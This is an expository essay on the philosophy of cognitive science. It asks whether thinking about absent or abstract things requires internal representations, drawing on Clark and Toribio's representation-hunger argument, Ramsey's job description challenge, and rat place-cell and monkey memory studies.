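# Whether Thinking About Absent or Abstract Things Requires Internal Representations

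## What the question is and what counts as an internal representation

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands in for something else and that the system uses as a stand-in. Almost all explanations in cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind, rely on such states. For example, a cognitive scientist might say that a rat finds its way home because its brain contains something like a map. Anti-representationalists hold that the best explanations of cognition make no use of internal representations. Their view gained ground in the early 1990s, and the most persistent objection to it concerns how people and animals deal with things they cannot simply perceive.

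Someone choosing coffee beans in a supermarket may be shopping for tomorrow morning's coffee. Light reaches her eyes from the shelf and the packet, but not from that coffee, because it does not exist yet. Someone picking out the objects in a room that belong to the pope can see a ring, some robes, a mitre and a staff, but no shape or texture common to them all marks them as his. A perfect copy of the ring in a jeweller's window would look just like the pope's.

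In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio used the term "representation-hungry" for tasks that seem to need internal representations because their targets are absent or abstract. An absent target, such as tomorrow's coffee, sends the system no signal at the time. An abstract target, such as belonging to the pope, has physical signs that are too varied or noisy for the system to use directly.

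Clark and Toribio use the word "abstract" in an unusual way. Philosophers usually call numbers abstract, meaning that they have no place in space or time. Such things cannot send anyone a signal, so numbers count as absent in Clark and Toribio's vocabulary, as Facchin points out in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*. Someone who solves x² = 9 is dealing with an absent target, the number 3, much as the shopper is dealing with tomorrow's coffee. An abstract target in Clark and Toribio's sense always sends some signal, and the difficulty comes from what that signal is like.

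This covers a varied set of tasks. Picturing an actress with one's eyes shut is representation-hungry, but so is pushing a trolley down an aisle towards the coffee, even though the shopper is looking at and handling things the whole time. Recognising the same friend by her face and by her voice also qualifies, because the two signals have nothing physical in common. Facchin, himself an anti-representationalist, grants that the category ignores real differences between its members. An explanation of one task may therefore not explain the others.

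### Which representations are in dispute

Maps, stop signs, paintings and spoken sentences are public representations, which exist outside the head, where anyone can inspect them. Many philosophers think they get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who make and read them. Facchin knows of no anti-representationalist who has denied that public representations exist.

People also have beliefs, desires and mental images, and can report them. The shopper can say that she wants coffee tomorrow, and perhaps that she is picturing the cup. Facchin calls such beliefs, desires and images mental representations, and distinguishes them from the hidden states that cognitive scientists posit to explain what people can do. Scientists infer these hidden states from behaviour or look for them in brain recordings, rather than finding them by introspection, and argue that the behaviour would be hard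 to explain without them.

The dispute is about the hidden states, so a vivid mental image of a coffee cup does not settle it. The image is good evidence about what the shopper experiences, but much weaker evidence about the hidden states that get her to the right shelf. Clark and Toribio never appealed to introspection, though it would have given them a quick argument for reportable images and beliefs. Facchin takes this omission as a sign that they had the hidden states in mind. He also admits that anyone who wants to do away with representations altogether will eventually have to address beliefs and images.

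Anti-representationalists differ in what they deny. The sweeping version of their view holds that there are no internal representations and that the best accounts of cognition do not mention them. Some of its defenders deny less than they seem to. Radical enactivists, who explain the mind through an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, accept that some thinking is about things in the full sense, so that it can be true or false, but they deny that a physical item in the head carries that meaning. Clark and Toribio argued for such an item, a concrete stand-in inside the system, so radical enactivists still disagree with them on this question.

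### What a stand-in would have to be

Clark and Toribio took their definition from the philosopher John Haugeland, who had proposed in 1991 that a system is representational when it meets these conditions:

1. It coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present to it.
2. It does so by having something else stand in for that thing.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme.

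The shopper clearly meets the first condition, since her actions are aimed at a cup of coffee that does not exist. The parties disagree about whether anything in her head meets the other two. The scheme requirement rules out one-off tricks. A stand-in should belong to a family of states that could stand for a range of related things, just as the conventions of map-making allow for maps of many places.

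Facchin objects that the definition is circular because it defines a representational system in terms of a representational scheme. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but a defender could probably avoid the word "representational" by describing the scheme as a set of states that vary systematically with a range of targets. The phrase "stand in" is harder to fix. Clark and Toribio say very little about what a stand-in is, and later philosophers have done a good deal of work trying to explain it.

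Part of the answer is uncontroversial. Egan explains in *How to Think about Mental Content* that a representation has a physical form, through which it can cause things, and a meaning. Philosophers call the physical state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. With a road map, the vehicle is a sheet of inked paper and the content is the layout of the roads. In the shopper's case, the vehicle, if there is one, is some pattern of activity in her brain, and the content is tomorrow's coffee. The vehicle can be present when the coffee is not, which is what makes the idea attractive. The vehicle can also be intact while the content is wrong, as with a legible map of roads that have since been rerouted.

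It is much less clear what ties a vehicle to its content. One family of theories holds that an inner state represents something because it varies reliably with that thing, as the number of rings in a trunk varies with the age of the tree. Such a state is a tracker. The rival family holds that an inner state represents something because its parts are related to one another as the parts of that thing are, as in a map. Such a state is a structural representation. Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, traces both ideas to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who sorted everyday signs into those that work by resemblance, by a causal or lawlike link, or, like words, by convention alone. Some philosophers doubt that trackers and structural representations are ultimately different, and Facchin leaves the matter open.

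The stock example of a structural representation is the rat's cognitive map. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, fire when the animal is in particular places. According to Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, the firing rates of these cells and the strength of the connections between them correspond to distances in the rat's surroundings. Correspondence is cheap, however, and Lee and Calder ask for more before they will call anything a structural representation:

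- The correspondence must guide what the animal does.
- The animal must be able to use the state "offline", for instance to plan a route before it sets off.
- The animal must be able to detect a mismatch between the state and the world, which in practice means correcting its map after a wrong turn.

The match only has to be as good as the task requires. They present all this as enough to make something a representation, but they allow for other kinds of representation.

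This definition bears on the coffee example because it includes offline use, meaning use of a state while its target is not acting on it. A state that worked only while its target was acting on it would not help the shopper, because tomorrow's coffee does not exist yet. It is also not obvious what a tracker of that coffee would be, since the coffee cannot yet cause anything in her head.

### Ramsey's demand: what job does the state do?

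Ramsey's job description challenge requires anyone who posits an internal representation to say, in physical or computational terms, what the state does in the system that makes it recognisable as a representation. He thinks a good deal of cognitive science fails to do this. Researchers call a state a representation but then say only that it responds to some input and passes an effect along, which is also true of countless things that nobody would call representations. Similarly, a biologist who calls a structure in a cell a pump must say how it pumps. If she can say only that it soaks up a certain chemical, her description fits a sponge better.

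Looser standards count things that are plainly not representations. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed in 1980 that one thing designates another, relative to some process, if the process takes the first thing as input and then behaves in a way that depends on the second. Ramsey's counterexample is a glass of beer. His digestive system takes in the beer, and what it does next depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his earlier meal. The psychologist Herbert Roitblat used an even looser definition, which counted any internal change caused by experience as a representation. By that definition, the claim that a brain contains representations is beyond dispute but uninformative.

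Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish having content from serving as a representation. The needle has content because its position depends on where magnetic north is, and so carries information about north. It serves as a representation because a walker uses it to choose a path. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that people navigate with compasses. A theory of trackers or of structural likeness is primarily a theory of content, so it may not answer Ramsey's question of what makes something serve as a representation.

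It is easy to explain how a compass serves as a representation, because a walker reads it. The brain has no such reader inside it, and adding one doesn't help. Daniel Dennett argued in 1978 that if a representation needs a reader with its own beliefs and goals, then psychology has explained one mind by placing a smaller one inside it, which also needs explaining. The job description for an internal representation therefore can't depend on a reader who already understands. It must also require more than being a link in a causal chain, or representations would be everywhere.

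Ramsey believes that structural representations can qualify as representations. If a system finds its way by using the resemblance between an inner structure and the terrain, the structure does what a map does, and calling it a map is as reasonable as calling the heart a pump. Lee and Calder agree and give the rat as an example. Ramsey does not think that trackers qualify. He therefore judges classical computational theories favorably, since they explain thinking as operations on inner symbols that together model the world. He is more critical of connectionist theories, which explain thinking through networks of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. His judgment of connectionist theories has critics, and it matters for artificial neural networks because they are built from units of this general kind.

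The demand that a mechanism do a recognisably representational job is useful but imprecise. Ramsey admits that whether a job meets this standard is a judgement call, and two careful people can judge the same mechanism differently. The demand does rule out the reply that we can always describe a system as if it had representations. We can describe even a rock as believing that it should stay still, so such a description doesn't show that a system has representations.

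### Why anyone doubted internal representations

One source of doubt was a set of robots that Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most robots of the time used their sensors to build a central model of the room and planned a path within it before moving. Brooks replaced the central model with several simple control loops that ran side by side, each connecting sensing to movement. One loop might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander, and loops added later could override earlier ones. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), he wrote that the state of the world largely determined what the robot did. The robots got around real rooms, which suggested that much sensible behaviour doesn't require planning with an inner model. Brooks still allowed for some representations, though many readers thought he opposed them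 all, so his work supports sweeping anti-representationalism less than his title suggests. Jordanous (2020), a history of the work also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply from another 1991 paper, where he said he rejected traditional artificial intelligence's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but accepted representations that are partial models of the world.

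The other source was James Watt's governor, an eighteenth-century device that keeps a steam engine turning at a steady speed although its load and steam pressure keep changing. The engine turns a spindle from which two weighted arms hang on hinges. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle valve; when it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. A computational device could do the same job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, working out a correction and adjusting the valve, but the governor does not follow these steps. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in the 1990s that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed of the engine. The speed continuously changes the angle while the angle, through the valve, changes the speed, and he thought equations describe this two-way influence better than talk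 of one thing standing in for another. Van Gelder (1998), in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, then put forward the general thesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, which he defended as an open empirical hypothesis. William Bechtel disputed his reading of the governor in the same year. In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who had earlier written warmly of van Gelder's argument admitted that Bechtel may have been persuasive on part of it. The two sides agree on how the governor works but disagree about what a state has to do to count as a representation, which is Ramsey's question.

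Clark and Toribio thought the examples fell short because the obstacle in front of the robot and the speed of the engine are both present at the time and provide a usable signal.

Researchers now also look for internal representations in artificial neural networks, whose inner states they can record in full. An activation is the set of numbers a network computes at one layer while processing an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier or direction that researchers use to read a property from a network's activations. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see how the output changes.

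## The case that absent and abstract targets call for inner stand-ins

Clark and Toribio were willing to grant that Brooks's robots and Watt's governor work without internal representations. They objected to the general conclusion that other people drew from such cases. In a form close to Facchin's reconstruction, their argument runs:

1. A robot avoiding an obstacle, or a governor regulating an engine, receives a signal from the thing it deals with, and that signal is enough to steer what it does.
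2. In other tasks the target sends no signal, or none that the agent can use directly.
3. People and animals still succeed at many of these tasks.
4. They could not succeed without some information about the target.
5. The target does not supply that information at the time, so something inside the agent seems to supply it. The obvious candidate is an inner state that stands in for the target.
6. Nobody has explained success at such tasks without stand-ins, so the robots and the governor do not justify a general rejection of internal representations.

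The argument depends mostly on the step from a target that sends the agent no signals to a stand-in inside the agent, and that step has two gaps. First, the information could come from something else in the surroundings, as Facchin objects. Second, as Ramsey's challenge made clear, an inner state can carry information and affect behaviour without standing in for anything. A bruised knee, for example, carries information about yesterday's fall and changes how a person walks today, but it does not stand in for the fall.

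### The macaques

Clark and Toribio illustrated the argument with macaques. When two macaques fight, the support of a high-ranking female often decides the outcome, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. A macaque is therefore wise to avoid fighting any monkey it has seen grooming such a female. Macaques often do avoid these fights, even long after the grooming has stopped.

Suppose monkey A watches monkey B groom a high-ranking female in the morning, and in the afternoon A and B want the same piece of fruit. The grooming is over, and the female's support for B has not yet come and never will if A backs down. A receives no signal from either event, so both are absent targets. Rank is probably an abstract target, since its outward signs, if it has any, presumably vary a good deal. A still gives way. Clark and Toribio concluded that a good explanation "will prima facie need to acknowledge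 some kind of representations" of places in the hierarchy, as well as stored knowledge of past grooming.

Facchin thinks learned association might be enough to explain the macaque case. Researchers who compare the minds of different species usually follow Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a sophisticated mental process when a simpler one would explain its behaviour. They posit a representation only when they have reason to think association cannot explain the behaviour. Macaques have a fair number of visible cues from which to form associations. Monkeys that groom each other tend to stay close together, partly because grooming requires it and partly because they tolerate each other's company. Social monkeys also display dominance and submission in stereotyped ways, some so clear that untrained human observers can work out the hierarchy. A could learn to associate B with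 a dominant female just by often seeing them together.

This explanation works well if B spends most of the day beside the female, but less well if A has seen them together only once. An experiment could help separate the two explanations by letting A watch a single bout of grooming between monkeys that otherwise keep apart. But even the associative explanation requires a change in A's brain that outlasts the morning, because A gives way when the female is nowhere in sight. The two sides disagree about whether that change functions as a representation.

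### Abstract targets need a separate argument

The pope's ring, robes, mitre and staff send signals, unlike the morning's grooming, but those signals share no feature that marks the objects as his. Clark and Toribio thought that a system responding to a property like belonging to the pope must begin by "subsuming a variety of superficially very different inputs under some common rubric". The system can then do further processing on a single inner item whose content corresponds to that property.

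A common inner state would be useful because it can reduce the number of links needed between objects and responses. For example, a housekeeper might have to keep the pope's belongings out of the charity box, dust them with a soft brush, and lock them up at night. If there are four kinds of belongings, connecting each kind directly to each of the three responses takes 4 × 3 = 12 links. If all four kinds lead to one inner state, which leads to the three responses, 4 + 3 = 7 links are enough.

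The larger benefit comes when she learns something new. If someone tells her that a pair of slippers also belongs to the pope, she needs only one extra link to have all three responses to the slippers, while a housekeeper with twelve separate habits would have to acquire three new ones. Such quick transfer is therefore decent evidence for a common inner state.

Responding to an abstract target is stronger evidence that a system has an inner state combining different signals than that this state is a representation. A burglar alarm combines signals from doors, windows and floor pads in one circuit, but people can reasonably disagree about whether the circuit represents an intruder. Clark and Toribio's argument about abstract targets, unlike their argument about absent ones, doesn't depend on a shortage of signals, so pointing out that the surroundings are full of information doesn't fully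 answer it.

### A claim of necessity or an unmet challenge

Several critics have taken Clark and Toribio to mean that representation-hungry tasks are impossible without representations. Ramsey reads the argument as nearly true by definition because, on his view, Clark and Toribio describe the tasks as thinking and reasoning, which are already representational notions. Degenaar and Myin (2014) and Zahnoun (2021) also treat the argument as a claim about what is necessary. Degenaar and Myin deny that absence and abstractness make the difference Clark and Toribio need. If this reading is right, a single conceivable mechanism that did such a task without a stand-in would refute the argument.

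Facchin reads it instead as an empirical challenge, and the original wording supports him. "Prima facie" means "at first sight", an odd qualification for a necessary truth. Clark and Toribio also thought it conceivable that object recognition, counterfactual reasoning and responses to abstract features would one day yield to "some unexpected, representation-free, kind of explanation". They objected that "the empirically driven anti-representationalist vastly overstates her case" by generalising from a few tasks of the wrong kind. Ramsey's reading fits counterfactual reasoning better than it fits the macaques, whose behaviour one can describe purely in terms of who fights whom.

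As a challenge, the argument is harder to refute but establishes less. Anti-representationalists have to explain what macaques and shoppers actually do, so an imaginary mechanism is not enough. But the argument is a judgement about the state of research in 1994, and later research could overturn it. Facchin puts the burden of proof on anyone who posits a representation, while Clark and Toribio put it on anyone who denies representations across the board. These demands are compatible, because the claim that no cognition involves representations needs a lot of support, and so does the claim that a macaque has a model of the hierarchy in its head.

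### Emulators, coordination with absence, and planning

Clark later worked with the philosopher Rick Grush on a kind of stand-in with a much more definite job, called an emulator. The idea comes from a problem in the control of movement. When someone reaches for a cup, signals from her moving arm take time to reach her brain, and by then the arm is somewhere else. "We effectively live in the past", as Franklin and Wolpert put it in a 2011 paper that Facchin quotes. An emulator is an inner model that receives a copy of each command on its way to the muscles and predicts what the arm will do. In symbols:

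ŝ(t+1) = f(ŝ(t), u(t))

Here ŝ(t) is the current estimate of the arm's position and speed, u(t) is the command, and f is the model's rule for how the arm responds to commands. When real feedback arrives, the system compares it with the prediction and corrects the estimate.

An emulator can also run without any input from the arm. The brain stops the commands from reaching the muscles but still sends copies to the emulator, which uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. The emulator thus predicts a series of positions that the arm never takes. Grush used this to explain how people imagine movements.

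Emulators improve on the original argument by giving "standing in" a clear meaning. The prediction replaces a signal from the arm in a circuit that would otherwise use that signal. If emulators exist, they also provide the offline use and error correction that Lee and Calder require of a structural representation. Still, predicting the position of one's own arm a fraction of a second ahead is very different from planning tomorrow's coffee, and it is unclear how an emulator would help anyone recognise the pope's belongings. Some theorists explain motor control without predictive models, so they would not accept that it relies on emulators.

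Nicoletta Orlandi (2020) treats representing as a kind of coordination with what is absent. On this view, absence is part of what makes a state a representation, whereas Clark and Toribio treated it as a sign that a task probably needs one. This explains why absent targets have looked like the best case for representations. It also revives Ramsey's worry, because if any inner state that coordinates behaviour with something absent counts as a representation, then representation-hungry tasks involve representations by definition. The interesting question would then be whether such a state does anything more than a bruise, which is also left by something no longer present.

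Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, argues that both sides have overlooked a third kind of representation-hungry task: planning agency, the ability to settle on a plan and then act on it over time. Even if anti-representationalists can explain thinking about absent and abstract things, he argues, it is very difficult to see how they could explain planning, because planning does not reduce to such thinking. The coffee shopper gives some idea of why. Picturing tomorrow's cup won't get her the coffee. She has to buy beans today, remember that the grinder is at her sister's house, and get up early enough to use it, and these steps have to fit together.

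Schlosser also responds to modest anti-representationalists, who accept representations for some higher kinds of thinking but hold that skilled, fluent activity, such as driving or improvising jazz, does not involve them. They object that representational explanations of such activity are clumsy and posit too much, since a pianist would seem to need a separate mental state for every movement of every finger. The usual reply appeals to motor schemata, which are learned sets of commands that represent goal states and run automatically to carry out a person's intentions. A beginner on the guitar attends to each finger in turn, but with practice she only has to intend the chord, and eventually only the tune.

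Schlosser admits that this reply on its own produces only a stand-off, because it offers a representational explanation of something the other side can also explain. But he considers modest anti-representationalism unstable, and the example of the guitarist suggests one reason why. If her intention to play the tune is a representation, and it guides the chords, which guide her fingers, it is hard to say where the representations stop.

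### Recordings from rats on their way to a goal

The macaque example rests on behaviour alone. Neuroscientists have also recorded brain activity in animals dealing with absent targets. Some of the best recordings come from place cells, the hippocampal cells that underlie the rat's cognitive map.

In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded as many as 250 hippocampal neurons at once in four rats. The rats were tested in an arena two metres square with 36 wells in the floor. On each trial, a rat first searched for liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more at a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed the next day. The rats reached home faster and by shorter paths than they reached the unpredictable wells, which showed that they remembered where home was and could not simply detect chocolate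 from a distance. The chocolate at home was an absent target for a rat on the far side of the arena.

While a rat paused, its place cells sometimes fired together in a short burst. Pfeiffer and Foster used a statistical decoder, based on where each cell normally fired, to translate the bursts into positions. Across all sessions, 2,028 bursts traced smooth paths through the arena, each between 40 and 199 centimetres long. These bursts lasted about a tenth of a second on average. To check how often such paths would appear by chance, the researchers shuffled the data by swapping the cells' identities or moving their preferred places. None of the 2,028 paths had more than a 2% probability of arising by chance. However, only between a quarter and 44% of the candidate bursts, depending on the session, passed the tests for length, duration and smoothness.

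The paths had a good deal to do with what the rat did next:

- When the rat was away from home, its paths ended at home more often than anywhere else. This was not just familiarity, because places where the rats had spent more time showed no such effect.
- The well that had most recently held the unpredictable reward, and was now useless, got little representation.
- The paths matched the route the rat was about to take much better than the route it had just taken. When the rat went somewhere other than home, they matched that route too, and home featured less in them.
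- During the first 19 trials of each day the unpredictable wells never repeated, so every trip home combined a start and a finish in a new way. The match with the coming route held for these trips as well.

The last result matters most for Clark and Toribio's argument, because a rat replaying a familiar journey would not produce the right path for a journey it had never made. It looks very much like the offline use of a map. The sequences predicted where the rat went, but Pfeiffer and Foster did not alter a sequence to see whether the rat would then go somewhere else, so their experiment doesn't show that the sequences guide behaviour. They cite earlier work in which electrical stimulation disrupted the brain waves that accompany such bursts. In awake animals, this impaired working memory, which holds information for a short time, but not longer-established memory of fixed locations. The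 bursts therefore probably do something useful, though this doesn't show that the path in a burst guides the route the rat takes. The arena also had no barriers, so the experiment didn't test whether the sequences would trace a path around an obstacle.

Place cells also fire in sequence while a rat is moving. In *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, Wikenheiser and Redish (2015) linked those sequences to where the rat is heading.

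*Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* makes a more striking claim, that a rat can produce a firing sequence for a path it has never walked. Rats stayed on a track while the researchers put food on one of two arms that the rats had not yet explored. During the rest period that followed, some bursts of firing matched the order in which the cells later fired when the rats ran along the arm with the food. There was no such match for the other arm. The referees urged caution because backward sequences were as common as forward ones, which fits poorly with the idea that the rat was constructing a path towards the food, and because another group had reported similar sequences in rats that had not seen the new place or any food in it.

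Lai and colleagues (2023) found that rats could activate the neural codes for remote places using a brain-machine interface, which turns recorded brain activity into an effect outside the body. The interface gives the activity a definite use. But the researchers' equipment decodes the activity as a place, so the result is weaker evidence about how the rat's own brain interprets it.

### Whether anyone has observed a representation

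Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, think that philosophers are wrong to treat representations as theoretical posits at all. On their account, neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, and representations are as real as neurons. They count an inner signal as a representation of the world if it meets these conditions:

1. The signal carries information about something outside the system, in the sense that it makes some state of affairs more probable.
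2. A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar external states.
3. The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

They add that the system must have the function of producing such signals. This allows for error, because a signal can occur when the thing it is supposed to indicate is missing.

Thomson and Piccinini set aside the neural representation of space, so their evidence on absent targets comes mainly from studies of memory. In one standard task, a monkey keeps its eyes on a central spot while a cue flashes elsewhere on the screen. After a delay, usually one to 40 seconds, the spot disappears and the monkey earns a reward for looking where the cue had been. Most of the neurons researchers recorded in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, kept firing through the delay in a way that depended on the cue.

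The neurons' activity might have reflected preparation for the eye movement rather than memory of the cue. To separate the two, Funahashi and colleagues trained monkeys to look away from the cued direction on some trials. The activity of 59% of the neurons depended on the direction of the cue, and that of 25% on the direction of the movement. They also found that damage to the prefrontal cortex impaired performance when the monkey had to remember the cue, but not when the cue stayed on the screen. This difference fits Clark and Toribio's argument about absent targets well.

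Thomson and Piccinini also offer a general argument from information theory. Suppose that a cue X affects a later eye movement Z only by way of the animal's state Y during the delay. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the cue could have appeared in any of eight places with equal probability, and the monkey always looks at the right one, its eye movement carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the cue. Its state during the delay must have carried at least 3 bits too.

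This comes close to proving Clark and Toribio's claim that the information has to come from somewhere, but it assumes that nothing outside the animal preserved the cue. It also shows only that the inner state carries information, which a bruise does too. Thomson and Piccinini need the rest of their conditions to show that the state is a representation. They also say that they are not explaining how people represent things that don't exist, such as unicorns, or abstractions, such as numbers, so their argument doesn't cover the person solving x² = 9.

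Birdsong is perhaps their best example of an absent target. A young songbird memorises a tutor's song, and in some species then goes for months without hearing or practising it. When it starts to sing, it babbles at first, then gradually shapes the sounds until they match the tutor's song. A bird that loses its hearing before this stage never achieves the match. The bird seems to be comparing its own singing with a stored version of a song it no longer hears. In swamp sparrows, researchers found neurons in a region called HVC that respond especially strongly to the tutor's song, and disrupting activity in that region prevented young birds from acquiring the song. Unlike the rat experiments, this evidence combines a long absence, error correction and an intervention, though it doesn't reveal the stored song itself.

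In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini writes that neuroscientists first posited representations in the nineteenth century, when they had no way of observing them, and have since developed techniques for measuring and manipulating them. Drayson, in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, disputes that these techniques give access to representations independently of theory. She distinguishes between the arguments from observation and from manipulation, and rejects the conclusion that both are meant to support. The rat recordings show why someone might agree with her. An electrode registers voltage, and a decoder relates the voltage to places. The further claim that the activity is about a place, and that the rat uses it as such, depends on a theory of representation.

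Facchin uses the appeal to observation against representationalists in *Neural Representations Unobserved* (2023). Many philosophers now hope that cognitive neuroscience will explain the mind by describing brain mechanisms with identifiable parts. Facchin argues that only structural representations are compatible with that hope, and that they ought to be observable if they are parts of a mechanism. He also argues that nobody has observed any, at any scale of neural activity.

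His conclusion does not directly contradict Thomson and Piccinini's, because the two papers apply different tests. A prefrontal neuron that keeps firing after a cue has gone could meet Thomson and Piccinini's conditions without being anything like a map. The disagreement is sharper over place cells, the standard example of a map in the brain. There is very good evidence that their firing maps systematically onto places, but weaker evidence that the rat's brain uses this mapping when it chooses a route, and both tests depend on such use.

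Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests asking instead what talk of representation allows neuroscientists to do. He answers that it lets them use the environment as a model of the brain. If a mouse reliably takes an efficient route home, the geometrical relation between its outward path and the way back is a rough model of what its brain does. Saying that the hippocampus represents distances and directions applies that model to the brain's inner workings. Neuroscientists talk of misrepresentation when the brain departs from the model.

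Richmond compares this with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers understand its gears by describing them in terms of the sun and the moon, without having to decide whether the gears really represent anything. He calls his approach methodological nominalism. He leaves open whether the property of neural representation exists, and denies only that we must define it to explain why neuroscience succeeds.

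If Richmond is right, the success of a phrase like "the rat's hippocampus represents the way home" does not establish that a stand-in exists, and Clark and Toribio would need a further argument for one. He suggests that such talk is likely to be most useful for complicated systems whose abilities concern things outside them and which are unlikely to have a simple dynamical shortcut from input to output. A rat crossing an arena to a remembered well fits that description much better than Watt's governor does.

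## The reply that absence and abstractness make no difference

Some anti-representationalists answer Clark and Toribio one task at a time. They take a task that seems to need a stand-in, such as imagining an action, and offer a model that does it without one. Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, ask a more general question: why should an absent or abstract target call for a stand-in if a present and simple one does not? They test two theses:

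- **ABSENT:** explaining how people and animals deal with absent things necessarily involves mental representations.
- **ABSTRACT:** explaining how they deal with abstract things necessarily involves mental representations.

They use "mental representations" to mean inner vehicles with specific contents, which are the hidden states that Clark and Toribio had in mind. They take no position on whether there are other good reasons to posit such states. If seeing a table requires an inner representation, remembering the table probably requires one too, but not because the table is absent.

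They therefore conclude that whether people need representations to deal with the absent and the abstract depends on whether they need them for simpler things. This would be awkward for Clark and Toribio, who were willing to grant that robots and governors do the simpler things without representations.

### The removed sideboard

Degenaar and Myin imagine someone who has to walk around a sideboard to reach the other side of her kitchen. After some years the sideboard is removed, but she keeps walking the same curve, perhaps because the lights are off or she is thinking about something else. If ABSENT were true, removing the sideboard would be enough to make her behaviour representational. That is hard to believe, since nothing about her has changed. If she represented the sideboard before, she still does, and if she only responded to it without representing it, the same process is still running.

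This is a good argument against the claim that absence is enough to require internal representations. It tests Clark and Toribio's argument less directly, because they care about whether a signal from the target steers the behaviour. Someone who walks the same curve with and without the sideboard was probably never steering by the sight of it, or she would have straightened her path once it was gone. So she may never have used a signal from the sideboard. A fairer comparison would involve someone who steers by a signal and then has to manage without it.

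Suppose instead that the sideboard is still there but the hall is dark. The woman gets no signal from it but avoids it anyway, so she is dealing successfully with an absent target in Clark and Toribio's sense. To do this, she might need only a habit of taking three steps and then bearing left.

It is debatable whether such a habit stands in for the sideboard. It exists because of the sideboard, fits its shape and protects her shins. But it works only for one walk from one starting point. It would also fail Lee and Calder's test for a structural representation, since she cannot use it to plan a route before she sets off.

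### Imagery as re-enacted perception

A defender of ABSENT could object that the example is contrived, because avoiding a sideboard normally involves a real sideboard. Degenaar and Myin therefore turn to visual imagery, where the object is normally absent. They consider the view that imagery is virtual perception, which holds that someone who imagines a thing at least partly re-creates the condition she would be in if she were perceiving it.

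On the standard version of this view, perception builds an inner representation and imagery reactivates it. But some theorists think that perception involves no inner representation. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, for example, hold that seeing a red patch consists in actively exploring it, with particular eye and head movements changing the stimulation from the patch in particular ways. Nigel Thomas describes imagining as a partial and mostly hidden performance of the routine one would use to recognise the object if it were there. If such theories are right, imagining need not involve representations either, so whether it does depends on the theory of perception and not on the absence of the object.

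Degenaar and Myin cite some evidence for this approach:

- Many of the brain areas involved in perception are also involved in imagery.
- People who imagine an object spontaneously make some of the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it.
- Making random eye movements disrupts imagery.

The overlap between brain areas supports the idea that imagery resembles perception, but it fits the representational version equally well. The eye movements fit the exploration theories well, but they are weaker evidence against a stored inner picture, because moving the eyes might help someone retrieve parts of it.

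Degenaar and Myin think the obvious differences between seeing and imagining can also be explained without representations. What a person sees changes when she moves, and a sudden flash grabs her attention. This is much less true of imagery. They suggest that this difference in bodily engagement could explain how people know they are only imagining. People also have more control over what they imagine than over what they see, but an argument from that control to representations would need its own defence.

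Schlosser finds the account of imagery unclear because direct perception, which involves no representations, seems to require that the thing perceived be present. In O'Regan and Noë's theory, a person who sees the red patch changes the stimulation she receives from it by moving. She can still make some of those movements when she imagines the patch, but no patch is there to stimulate her.

Something inside her might supply the missing response, such as an emulator that predicts what would follow from a movement. But then an inner process would supply what the patch supplies when it is present, so absence would make a difference. Degenaar and Myin could reply that a partial routine is enough for imagining, which is usually a poorer experience than seeing. That may be true, but someone would have to show how movements without any response can amount to imagining red rather than green.

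Imagery is also only one way of dealing with absent things. Schlosser objects that the account gives no indication of how people reason about hypothetical cases or deliberate about the future. Degenaar and Myin suggest that sophisticated thinking might involve only public symbols, but they do not develop the idea.

### Many causes with one effect

Clark and Toribio thought that, for abstract targets, different signals must first lead to a common inner state that further processing can use. Degenaar and Myin do not dispute that signals converge, but they ask why convergence should make the inner state a representation. A person can move a small piece of iron by pushing it with her hand, blowing on it or attracting it with a magnet. These causes are physically very different and have the same effect, but the iron's movement does not represent any of them.

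The iron is not a perfect parallel, because nothing in the example depends on its movement afterwards, whereas a housekeeper who recognises the pope's belongings goes on to dust them and lock them up. A better example is Ramsey's, the rate at which a car's spark plug fires, which Facchin uses in his own defence of anti-representationalists. The rate depends on a varied set of pedal positions and cruise-control settings, so the plug responds to an abstract target in Clark and Toribio's sense. The sparks also ignite the fuel that drives the car. A mechanic can explain all this without saying that the firing rate represents anything.

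The spark plug illustrates Ramsey's general complaint about trackers. Grush (2008), reviewing Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered* under the same title, gives another example. If passing an effect along were enough for representation, the immune system's responses would represent diseases.

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to narrow the category by requiring that a system use the state to produce behaviour. Ramsey argues that this still isn't enough. The spark plug example suggests one reason, since a car uses the firing of its plugs in an ordinary sense of "use". A defender of Dretske would probably answer that a car does not behave in the relevant sense, but they would then need an account of behaviour to explain what makes a state a representation.

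Degenaar and Myin also see no relevant difference between simple and abstract targets. Once different signals have produced a common inner state, that state does what a single clear stimulus does in the simple case. If a robot can respond to a wall without representing it, responding to the inner state should not require representation either.

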